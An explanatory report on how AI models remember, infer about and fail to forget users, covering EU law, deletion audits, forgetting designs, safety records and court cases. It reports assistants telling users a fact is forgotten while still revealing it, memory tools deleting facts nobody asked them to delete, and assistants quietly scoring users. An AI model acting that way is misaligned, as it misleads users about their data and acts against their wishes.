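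Proof would be the biggest obstacle, because the user sees only one letter and has no reason to suspect that the relationship chats affected it. A regulator could request many letters with and without the label and compare them, much as Fang and colleagues did with profiles. The Commission expects companies to show that their scoring is justified when a regulator checks, but this helps only if someone starts a check.

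Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't apply, because one disappointing letter isn't a decision about the user that has significant effects. If the employer bought the "unreliable" label and relied on it to reject applicants, the case would closely resemble SCHUFA's.

The second case is easier, because the service restricts the user for behavior on that same service. Most disagreements would be about proportion. A week without access seems fair after several threats, but a lifetime ban for two crude jokes does not. A ban would also be unjustified if the software had misread a crime novel the user was writing.

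It also matters which services the company locks. Suppose it runs the user's email and photo storage too, and locks them because the user wrote threats with its chatbot. The company would argue that these services are all one account under one set of rules. The user would reply that the threats have nothing to do with ten years of family photos. If the user didn't also email the threats, the user's argument seems better.

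Losing an account could also count as a significant effect under Article 22 if the user needs the account for work. If software alone makes that decision, the company might rely on the exception for contracts, but it would then have to offer a review by a person.

### What the law leaves to designers

No EU law sets a maximum age for an assistant's memories. The GDPR requires companies to delete data that they no longer need for its purpose, even if nobody asks. But the company defines the purpose, and if that purpose is to personalize answers for as long as someone has an account, it can claim to need nearly everything for decades. A regulator could challenge such a vague purpose. Until one does, designers decide how long an assistant keeps even a record of a user's passing mood.

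Companies also decide whether their assistants make lasting judgments about users. A company could rate every European user's patience and use the ratings only to choose a suitable tone. It would need a legal basis, and users could ask to see their rating and object to it, but the social-scoring ban probably wouldn't apply. So the law doesn't require an assistant to refuse to score its users.

Some design choices make the law much easier to follow. If each inference links to the chats it came from, the company can find it when someone asks for erasure. Keeping relationship notes in relationship conversations would prevent the first case, because the notes couldn't weaken a cover letter, and nobody would have to prove what made the letter weak.

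There is also a legal reason to delete scores no later than the text they are based on. Anthropic can keep the classification scores of a flagged chat for years after deleting its text. If one of those scores then contributed to a significant automated decision, the user would probably be entitled to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but Anthropic could no longer give one without the text.

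## How can an assistant be built to forget, and does deletion work?

Deletion works only partly in current assistants. It usually removes the copy the user can see, but other copies, and conclusions the software drew from them, may remain. Engineers know how to delete much more thoroughly, but doing so also removes some memories the user wanted to keep. Keeping information out of memory from the start avoids many of these problems, but the filters that do this sort information by topic, so they are poor at catching judgments about the user.

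### What each button removes

Suppose the parent who typed "I shouted at my son again" now wants ChatGPT to forget it. The remark is in the chat log. ChatGPT may also have written a saved memory about it and included it in the synthesized summary. Each of OpenAI's controls deals with only part of this.

| What the parent does | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The chat, from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Any saved memory made from it, and files saved separately |
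| Archives the chat | Nothing | Everything |
| Deletes the saved memory | The note | The chat, and a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though ChatGPT refers to it less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The chats |
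| Turns memory off | Nothing | The chats |

The parent has to delete the chat as well as the memory. If the chat is still there when they turn memory back on, ChatGPT may create a new memory of the remark from it. Connected apps work in a similar way. Disconnecting an email account stops future access, but OpenAI keeps any conversation that already used the emails until the user deletes it.

OpenAI says that backups may hold a business customer's deleted library file for up to 30 additional days. Courts can also suspend deletion, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025 in a lawsuit by *The New York Times*. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had been preserving deleted chats and temporary chats, which surprised some users who thought those chats were gone.

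Deleting a whole chat also removes messages the user may want to keep. Ohrimenko (2026) notes in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that ChatGPT users can't delete a single message. The parent would therefore lose all the bedtime advice in that conversation too. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but later replies that drew on them can stay in the chat. When Ohrimenko deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris from a Gemini conversation, the later replies still revealed the location. Copilot said it wouldn't retain a fact, and the fact disappeared from its list of saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deleted information resurfaces.

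### An audit of five assistants

In their FORGETMENOT audit, Jarin and colleagues measured how often this happens with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026. They invented two people, each with 83 personal details that came up in ordinary conversations about things like job applications and health.

The researchers first deleted the chats but left the memory in place. They asked the assistant about each detail and compared what it could recall with what the user could see. Then they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

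| Assistant | Details in visible memory | Details recalled when asked | Answers revealing a detail, before deleting the memory | The same, after deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | About 26% | 13.4% |

The first two columns of figures count a detail if it appeared at least once. The last two are lower because they give the share of all answers in which it appeared.

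Jarin and colleagues found that, on average, the visible memory contained 21% of the details while the assistants could recall 42%, so users could see only about half of what the assistants could recall. The paper summarizes this gap as about 20%, meaning percentage points. The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude listed as many details as it recalled, while Gemini and Copilot showed nothing.

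After full deletion, all five assistants still revealed personal details. Gemini revealed none in its answers to the direct questions shown here, but did in 2.9% of its answers to other kinds of questions. The remaining details were often the ones people would most want deleted. ChatGPT still mentioned drug use, a bowel disease and estrangement from parents, and Replika revealed mental health details in about 69% of its answers on that subject.

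The main reason for caution is that the test waited only 48 hours. OpenAI gives itself 30 days to delete a chat, so a leak after two days doesn't show that it broke its promise, though it does mean the assistant may reveal a secret two days after the user deletes it. Repeating the test after 31 days would show whether deletion was slow or had failed.

The figures for individual assistants are also shaky. After deletion, Copilot revealed a detail in 23.8% of direct answers in the first set of accounts, but in only 1.9% in a second set with different chat histories. Gemini's share was zero in the first set and 7.9% in the second. The audit used only two invented people, so a single deletion that didn't go through could change a company's result a lot. The researchers didn't have access to Gemini's option to delete all memories, so they had to use another method. OpenAI was moving free users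 to its new memory system during the audit, so ChatGPT may have been partway through the change when it was tested. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a detail such as relationship status has only a few possible values.

### The copy in the summary

An outside audit can't show where a surviving detail was stored, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business software company, built their own memory system in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*. They hid random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in long chat histories, had a model summarize the histories, and then deleted the codes in different ways. No model could guess such a code, so any code that appeared in an answer had survived the deletion.

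Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that someone can still extract from the system after deletion. They calculate it separately for the original messages and the summaries, and report the higher share. These are the results for two models, using summaries that list key facts about the user.

| Deletion method | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 21% | 20% |
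| Delete the code from the original message only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrite the summary from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Delete the code from messages and summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the code with a redaction marker everywhere | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original message was no better than doing nothing. All three methods that also dealt with the summary left nothing behind, so designers can choose among them on other grounds, such as cost. The test used only 50 chat histories, though, so finding no leaks is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

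Summarizing also protected most of the codes without any deletion, because the model usually left them out. People probing the system recovered about 60% fewer codes from summaries than from the raw messages, while the system remembered useful facts almost as well. A shorter memory can therefore be more private. But a summary is much more likely to omit an arbitrary code than the fact that a parent shouts, because summaries are meant to keep that kind of information.

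The score has a more serious limit for judgments, because it counts a code only if it appears character for character. If the parent's remark had become "User has poor self-control," the software could delete every copy of the word "shouted" and get a perfect score while the judgment stayed in the profile.

### Working out what the user deleted

An assistant can sometimes work out a secret even when no copy of it remains. In *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the secrets leave trails of ordinary messages. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner booking names the owner's spouse. Together these messages reveal the secret, though none does by itself.

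The researchers designed 456 such secrets and deleted every message that stated one outright. The assistants then answered fewer questions about the secrets, but the same model recovered 85–99% of the secrets when given the surviving clues directly. Letting a model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret reduced this to 39–76%, even though five well-chosen deletions were always enough.

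These percentages would be lower for most real secrets, because the researchers made sure that every secret left clues. The experiment still shows that an assistant's "I don't know" is poor evidence of deletion, since its search may have missed the clues that time. It also shows why judgments are hard to delete. "User has poor self-control" can be based on a dozen small remarks, and if the company deletes only that sentence, the same judgment may reappear in the next summary because the remarks are still there. To prevent this, the system would have to keep some record of the conclusion it must not draw.

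### Asking the assistant to forget

Many people just tell the assistant to forget something instead of looking for a button. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems that developers can build into an assistant, including the widely used Mem0. They wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget. Some requests concerned a single fact, some a whole subject or period, and some a conclusion that the user had never stated but that followed from other facts.

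No system fully honored more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The test was very strict, requiring a system to stop revealing the information even under pressure, keep every unrelated fact the researchers checked, and still be able to learn similar facts later. The systems did better on plain questions about the forgotten facts, but still gave the right response only 7–41% of the time.

Deletion usually failed because the request never reached the stored notes. The simplest system has no way to delete anything, so it saved "please forget my address" as another message and kept the address. LangMem did delete facts, but with one of the models it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to forget. These systems are tools for developers rather than finished products. Among finished products, ChatGPT lets users delete a saved memory by asking, but the chat it came from remains.

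### The price of deleting everything

If a company can't tell which notes contain traces of a message, it can delete every note that might. Ohrimenko proposes a strict rule under which deleting a message also deletes everything the model wrote with that message in its context, everything it wrote with those texts in its context, and so on. To apply the rule, the company needs only a simple record of what went into each reply. Nobody has to judge whether the parent's remark influenced a particular sentence.

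Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, apply the same rule with encryption. Their system, Linera, encrypts each note with a key that it can compute only from the keys of all the messages and notes the model saw when writing that note. Destroying the key to the parent's remark makes every note derived from the remark unreadable, including copies in old backups that the company can't easily edit.

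In the main test, an attacker who had stolen all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion. Giving each note its own key barely helped, because the attacker still recovered 67 secrets from other notes. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

The drawback is that the rule also destroys innocent notes. If a user deletes a random share *p* of their messages, and a note depends on *f* messages, the chance that the note survives is about

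(1 − *p*)ᶠ

If a user deletes 1% of their messages, a note based on four messages survives 96% of the time, but one based on 130 survives only 27%. The measurements fit this well. Deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the notes when the model summarized whole sessions, and 3.8% when it took notes on four messages at a time. The four-message notes also led to better answers.

A company can restore most of what it loses by having the model summarize the surviving messages again. But the result suggests that it should consider deletion before choosing how to take notes. A profile synthesized from a year of chats is about the worst design for this, since the system would have to rebuild it after nearly every deletion.

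Linera can't help if the parent also mentioned the shouting in another chat, or if someone copied the text out of the system before the deletion. It also can't remove the text from the model's weights. Training on a text slightly changes a huge number of parameters, which other texts also change, so there is no entry to delete or key to destroy. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the text, which is far too expensive for one remark. The UK's data protection regulator accepts, in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, that erasure "may not be possible" without retraining or deleting the model. Keeping chats out of training is much easier.

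### Designs that remember less

Designers can also limit what an assistant remembers or uses, so that users have less to delete.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | New memories from that conversation | The user has to choose it before typing anything |
| Expiry date | Old notes affecting answers | Lasting facts disappear too, unless someone exempts them |
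| Decay by age | Old notes counting as much as new ones | Rarely mentioned facts fade, and the text stays in storage |
| Project silo | Use of a note in the wrong context | The user has to sort their chats and repeat some facts |
| Refusal to write certain categories | Notes on those subjects | Useful facts on those subjects, plus the filter's mistakes |

A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" at the start. Users can't change this choice once the conversation has begun. If they later save the chat, it becomes a regular one that memory can use. Temporary chats work well for people who know in advance that a subject is sensitive, but they don't help the parent who unintentionally mentioned shouting while asking about bedtimes.

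Expiry dates don't require this foresight, but they have to apply to summaries too. If the note "User shouted at their son" expires after 30 days, but the profile based on it gets a new expiry date every night, the profile never expires. Each sentence in a summary should therefore expire when the notes it is based on do.

Decay is gentler. A common way to calculate it gives each note the weight

weight = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

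where *t* is the note's age and *h* is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a note has a weight of 0.5 after a month, 0.25 after two months and 0.125 after three. If the assistant ignores anything below 0.05, a note drops out of use after about 130 days.

This works well for a bad mood but is terrible for an allergy. If someone mentioned in January that they can't take penicillin and never had a reason to repeat it, the assistant would be ignoring the allergy by June. Using different half-lives solves the problem if the software can tell the two kinds of note apart. A mood with a half-life of three days drops out after 13 days, while allergies need no decay.

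Some systems instead let notes fade when they go unused. A note about an allergy could still fade before it is needed, because the allergy may not come up for years. Fading works even worse for judgments, because the assistant could use a note like "User is impatient" in every reply, and the note would then never fade.

Decay also leaves records recoverable. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, decay is the most common approach to forgetting, but a faded record can still come up if someone asks the right question. Even a "delete" command may keep the content. In the system that *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes, the command hides a note from ordinary searches but keeps its content for inspection. Both are forms of archival forgetting, which may be enough for someone who doesn't want to be reminded of something, but not for someone who fears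 a data breach or a court order.

ChatGPT's project-only memory blocks information in both directions, but a silo can also block it in only one. For example, ChatGPT's locked chats can draw on regular memory, and new messages in them don't affect other chats until the lock is removed. That seems a better fit for the parent, who wants the assistant to know the boy's age when giving advice but doesn't want the advice to come up in other chats.

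### What people want assistants to forget

A designer who wants an assistant to refuse to save certain categories of information to memory first needs a list of them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 American users to describe times when they had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. The researchers sorted the resulting 179 incidents into 15 categories.

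Privacy rules usually cover some of these subjects: identifying details, health, money, legal proceedings, sex and the body, ethnic background, and political or religious beliefs. The other eight are less familiar and include romantic relationships, family matters, tensions with friends or colleagues, and anything that could harm a career, such as looking for a new job while still employed. People also wanted assistants to forget traumatic events, activities that carry a stigma, moments of emotional vulnerability, and harsh things they had said about themselves.

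The incidents help explain why advice to share less doesn't work very well. Some people needed to reveal something to get help with their health or a legal problem. Others were upset, drunk or short of sleep when they shared it. Several tried to delete the information and still wondered whether it was "truly gone."

Xu and colleagues don't say how common each category is, because they recruited only people who already had such an incident to report. The list seems fairly complete for this group, since the last 50 people they recruited didn't add any new categories.

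But the survey asked only about information that users had shared, so it couldn't show whether they also wanted an assistant to forget what it had inferred about them. None of the 15 categories covers such inferences, and the closest is negative self-image. Someone who types "I'm useless at math" in a bad moment would presumably not want "struggles with math" in their profile a year later.

### The FENCE filter

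Xu and colleagues then built FENCE, a filter between the conversation and the assistant's memory. A user chooses which of the 15 categories to protect, and all are on by default. A small model on the user's machine checks each message. If a message falls into a protected category, the assistant still answers it, but the whole conversation stays out of memory.

By default, a protected conversation also disappears from the user's history after 24 hours, but the user can extend this to three days or a week. They can also keep the conversation in their history but out of memory, or treat it as an ordinary chat. A banner shows which categories the filter detected, so the user can see why the chat is protected. FENCE doesn't control what the model's provider does with the text.

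The filter makes a fair number of mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested it on 1,300 messages that three researchers had labeled by hand. The small model found 82% of the researchers' labels, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% with about the same share of false alarms, but using it would mean sending every message to Google. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the labels in everyday use, because most real messages are less sensitive than the ones in the test. A single false alarm also removes a whole conversation from memory, which is a nuisance if it contains months of work on a project.

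Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory system in sessions of about an hour. Each dealt with an invented situation based on something they had once wanted an assistant to forget. With the ordinary system, only three found the memory settings without help. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, which worked badly in Xie and colleagues' tests, and two deleted the conversation.

Twelve of the 15 participants understood the memory's behavior better with FENCE, ten found it easier to use, and ten trusted it more. These differences were statistically significant, but the reduction in mental effort was not. Several participants said they felt safer because the protection came before anything reached the memory.

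Participants read on screen that the prototype was protecting them, so their trust isn't evidence that it did. The study was also too short to show whether people would tire of false alarms or switch categories off. A better classifier wouldn't solve a problem that one participant noticed: a novelist's notes on a character's traumatic past belong to a sensitive category, but the novelist wants the assistant to remember them.

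### What refusing to score would require

FENCE would block the remark about shouting from being stored, because it concerns the parent's family. But like any filter that works by topic, it wouldn't stop an assistant from concluding, after 20 conversations about spreadsheets, that someone is unreliable. An assistant that declines to score its users needs a rule about what kinds of statements it stores, whatever the subject.

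A rule could let an assistant's memory contain what users said, did or asked for, but no evaluation of their character, ability, honesty or risk. It should cover numbers and labels as well as sentences, or a system could store a personality rating instead of a description. When users describe themselves, the memory should keep the source and date, as in "User said in March that they feel hopeless with money." Shortening this to "User is bad with money" would turn a passing complaint into the assistant's own judgment.

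Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT stored sensitive data despite its training, which suggests that telling the model to follow this rule won't be enough. Summaries need a separate check, because summarizing can turn three bad evenings into a trait. Each time the system rewrites a profile, a second program should compare every sentence with the messages it came from, and reject evaluations and anything without a source. The system should also write each new summary from the original messages. If it starts from the last summary, a judgment that the check misses once becomes evidence for the next summary.

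The check will miss some judgments, so it should cover the whole profile every time, not only the new sentences. Suppose one rewrite in 20 produces a judgment and the check misses one in ten of those. Then a judgment gets through in 0.5% of rewrites, and with a rewrite every night, the chance of at least one getting through in a year is 84%. Rechecking old sentences gives the program another chance to catch these judgments, although it may well miss the same phrase again.

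A model can also judge users from stored facts while it writes a reply, so the company has to test the assistant's behavior as well as its memory. Xie and colleagues' method would adapt well to this. They made two versions of each conversation that were identical except for the request to forget, so any difference in the results had to come from the request.

To test for scoring, the two versions would differ in one piece of past conduct. In one, the user admits to shouting at a child, insults the assistant or is caught in a lie. In the other, the user makes small talk of the same length. Both users then ask for the same unrelated things, such as a cover letter, a recipe and an explanation of compound interest. Graders who don't know which user is which compare the answers for quality, length, warmth and refusals. Because a model's answers vary anyway, the testers also need to compare answers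 given to pairs of identical users to see how much difference to expect by chance.

The test should also include related requests. If the parent asks about bedtime again, the assistant should take the shouting into account. Without such requests, an assistant that remembered nothing would pass, and the test would not measure whether it can remember without judging. Xie and colleagues avoid the same mistake by giving credit for forgetting only to systems that had first stored the fact.

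Testing 400 requests per group would probably reveal a large difference, such as the assistant refusing 2% of one group's requests and 5% of the other's. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% would take nearly 4,000 per group, but a company could run that many because software can generate the requests. A company could still pass on average while treating a few users badly, so it should check the worst pairs as well as the average.

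### Who should have to act?

None of these designs settles what happens when the user does nothing, as most users will. The strongest evidence for protective defaults is that only three of 15 people found the memory settings, though all 15 used AI at least weekly and had once wanted an assistant to forget something. Few people will learn the difference between seven controls, and Jarin and colleagues' results suggest that even those who do can't count on seeing everything they might want to delete.

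On the other hand, people want different things, so a default that suits one person will annoy another. One participant in the FENCE study let the assistant remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again, while another treated emotional conversations like diary entries that the assistant should never bring up.

A protective default can also be dangerous. FENCE blocks health information by default, so it would keep a penicillin allergy out of memory, and the user might assume the assistant knew. When a fact like this comes up, it would be better for the assistant to ask once, "Should I remember this?", which takes the user a second to answer. But if it asked about every sensitive remark, people would soon click yes without reading.

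The case for a default is much clearer for judgments. Users can choose whether an assistant should remember an allergy they mentioned, but they can't choose whether it should remember the label "unreliable" if they don't know it exists. An assistant also loses little by not storing such labels, since memory's clearest benefits come from facts and preferences. Someone learning Spanish can still turn on scoring for that project to track their level, and can see and delete the score there.

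## When should a record outlast the user's wish?

Some dangers become apparent only across several conversations, so an assistant that forgets each conversation can't notice them. This is the strongest objection to forgetting, and it justifies keeping some safety records after the user wants them deleted. These records can be much narrower than a memory profile, and the assistant itself rarely needs to read them.

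Suppose someone tells an assistant on Monday that they see no reason to go on, then deletes the chat out of embarrassment. On Tuesday they ask about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Many people ask this to treat a headache safely, so the question alone is no cause for alarm.

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask it is in danger, and a remark like Monday's is 50 times as common among them as among the rest. The remark multiplies the odds of danger by 50, from 1:999 to 50:999, or a chance of about 5%. That is easily enough for the assistant to ask how the user is. But about 19 in 20 users who make such a remark are in no danger, so calling the police would nearly always be a mistake.

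### Signs of a crisis

ChatGPT already carries some warning signs from one chat to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety work writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from the memory that personalizes answers. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

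OpenAI doesn't give the time limit in days or mention any way for users to read or delete a summary. Someone who deletes a chat therefore can't tell whether a summary of it remains.

In OpenAI's tests that spanned several conversations, its changes improved ChatGPT's safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the earlier rates. If these are relative improvements, 39% could be a rise from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%.

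The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. If the scale starts at 1, that could mean that most summaries had small errors, or that a sixth were completely wrong and the rest perfect. OpenAI gives no figure for how often ChatGPT writes a summary about someone who was never at risk, such as a person grieving for a friend who died by suicide. It found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without summaries. That is mildly reassuring, but an average over everyday chats may not reflect what happens to the few people who have a summary.

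People might not tell an assistant that they are in despair if they know it will keep a record. Cox and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that promised to forget suggests this, but there seems to be no public evidence on how often suicidal users hold back for this reason. Keeping the record for only a short time should help, because such a remark matters a lot the next day and very little a year later.

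Users could also decide in advance, while they are well, what an assistant should remember about a crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature that would let adults designate a trusted contact. Similarly, a user could agree that an assistant should keep signs of a crisis for a week, even if the user begs it to forget them the same night. The assistant would then be following the user's earlier wish instead of the later one.

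### Guessing who is a child

OpenAI started predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had their accounts. The prediction can override the birth date a user gave. If OpenAI predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay, and OpenAI stops showing ads.

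OpenAI admits that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. If 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, and the system found 90% of them but also misclassified 5% of the adults, it would put 90 minors and 45 adults in the teen version. A third of the people there would be adults. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so misclassifying even 1% of adults would affect millions of people. The system also keeps checking for new signals, which gives it more chances to mislabel someone.

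Users can at least see this age label in their account settings. When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, ChatGPT emails them and prompts them to verify their age. They do this by giving a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. This is a better remedy than most stored inferences have, but an adult still has to give another company a selfie or ID to correct a guess they never asked for.

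OpenAI is also attaching more consequences to the label it predicts, which weakens its reasons for not publishing an error rate. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is removing practical information about weapons and security systems from teen accounts, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

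### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old named Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning," OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The system had been looking for "furtherance of violent activities," according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

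Accounts of the internal debate differ slightly. About a dozen employees took part, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Fortune (2026), and Mother Jones (2026) attributes the final decision to company leaders. British Columbia is suing OpenAI, alleging that the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that allegation.

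Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026) describes a later Mother Jones investigation that found conversations about guns from September 2025, three months after the ban.

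OpenAI hadn't forgotten the first account, so the case isn't clearly an argument against forgetting. The company had flagged the chats, had people assess them and banned the account. It then kept the information to itself and failed to connect it to the second account. A better memory in ChatGPT would probably have changed nothing, because a new account starts with no memories.

The case does support keeping a record of serious bans, since a company can't recognize a returning user without one. A company also needs the record to review old bans when its criteria for referrals change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts to refine its criteria several months before the letter, and that under the new criteria it would report the June 2025 account. If the criteria were ready before February, applying them to old bans might have led to a call to the police in time.

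The new criteria account for people who may plan violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In the spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

Under further changes in October, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that people could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

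OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, objects that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. Based on February's user numbers, it is about one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users, so OpenAI is not reporting everyone who vents anger. But outsiders can't tell how many of the referred users were dangerous, or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the most useful thing it could include is what the police found.

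A lower threshold will harm some innocent people. A novelist whose account is paused can appeal to OpenAI, but winning the appeal won't erase a file the police have opened.

### Bans and closed conversations

An influence campaign can be invisible in any one chat, because asking for help with a political post is not unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts from Russia that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work under the wrong names and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind further Russian and Iranian campaigns.

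Investigators can find a group like this only by comparing accounts. If the operators could wipe OpenAI's logs by deleting their chats, they would presumably do so regularly. Investigators need a record of what each account did, when, and which other accounts it resembles, but they don't need a rating of anyone's honesty.

When OpenAI decides on a penalty, it takes past violations into account. The EU's social-scoring ban does not rule out such penalties if they are proportionate. OpenAI says that it may give users the reasons, and that it will reverse the penalty if their appeal succeeds. But it should commit to giving reasons when users lose their accounts, since they can't argue effectively against a reason they haven't heard.

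Anthropic chose a lighter response to people who abuse the assistant itself. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end a conversation if the user remains abusive after the model has repeatedly tried to redirect them. The user can't add to that conversation but can start another one immediately. Anthropic introduced this mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare. It instructed Claude not to end a chat when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others.

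So the abuse has a consequence, but the next conversation starts without a judgment of the user. This suits insults well, because someone who swore at Claude on a bad evening is usually no danger to anybody the next morning. It would do nothing to stop the Burke Institute's promoters, who would simply open another chat. (Anthropic can still keep a provider record if its automated systems flag the conversation.)

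ChatGPT's new way of ending chats looks similar, but OpenAI counts how often it happens to each user, which is a crude score. Keeping that count seems justified for repeated talk of hurting people, as long as old incidents eventually stop counting, but a count of insults to a chatbot would be much harder to defend.

### When a court wants the chats

A lawsuit between other people can also override a user's wish to delete something. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. *The New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence, but most of the people affected by the order had nothing to do with the dispute.

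OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September, so users could again delete new conversations, but the company still had to keep the chats it had already saved. The same judge later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered on December 3, 2026, that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be made public five days later, except those about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that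 the act applies to ChatGPT. This leaves open whether it does, but users' chats may not have the same protection as their email.

In this case the record may help people hold the company to account. Corley wrote that ChatGPT's responses to a troubled user who called herself a minor are a central issue in the lawsuits. A company that quickly deleted every chat would also delete the evidence of its product's failures. A company's arguments for its users' privacy can also protect the company. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier refused to give British Columbia's government the chats and is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

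But if a company keeps a record for safety, people with quite different aims may later read it in court. The entry "banned in June 2025 for violent content" would reveal much less about someone than months of chats, but victims' families would also learn much less from it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of the few chats that led to a serious penalty for as long as someone might appeal or sue, and let the user delete the rest.

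### Keeping safety records away from the assistant

These cases suggest that the provider should keep narrow, dated safety records that users can appeal, and that the assistant talking to the user shouldn't see them. A record might read "Account paused for seven days on October 3 after two threats against a named person. Delete after one year."

The main reason for the division is that irrelevant notes can distort a model's answers, as Fang and colleagues found. A note about threats could easily make a cover letter worse. An assistant also can't reveal a suspension to the user's landlord if it has never read about the suspension. And users can notice and contest a paused account, but they may never detect a slightly colder tone.

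The division fails in a crisis. If an assistant has no record that a user was in crisis on Monday, it will answer that user's question about painkillers on Tuesday as it would anyone else's. OpenAI's safety summaries break the proposed rule for this reason, and the exception seems justified.

Even then, the assistant doesn't need the whole record. A separate program could hold it and check whether each new message is relevant. On Tuesday the program might pass on one instruction, such as asking how the user is feeling before discussing doses. On Wednesday, when the same user wants a cover letter, it would pass on nothing. The program will sometimes misjudge what is relevant, since "help me write a letter to my children" could mean a birthday card or a farewell. A gentle question does little harm in either case, which is a good reason to limit the instructions the program can give.

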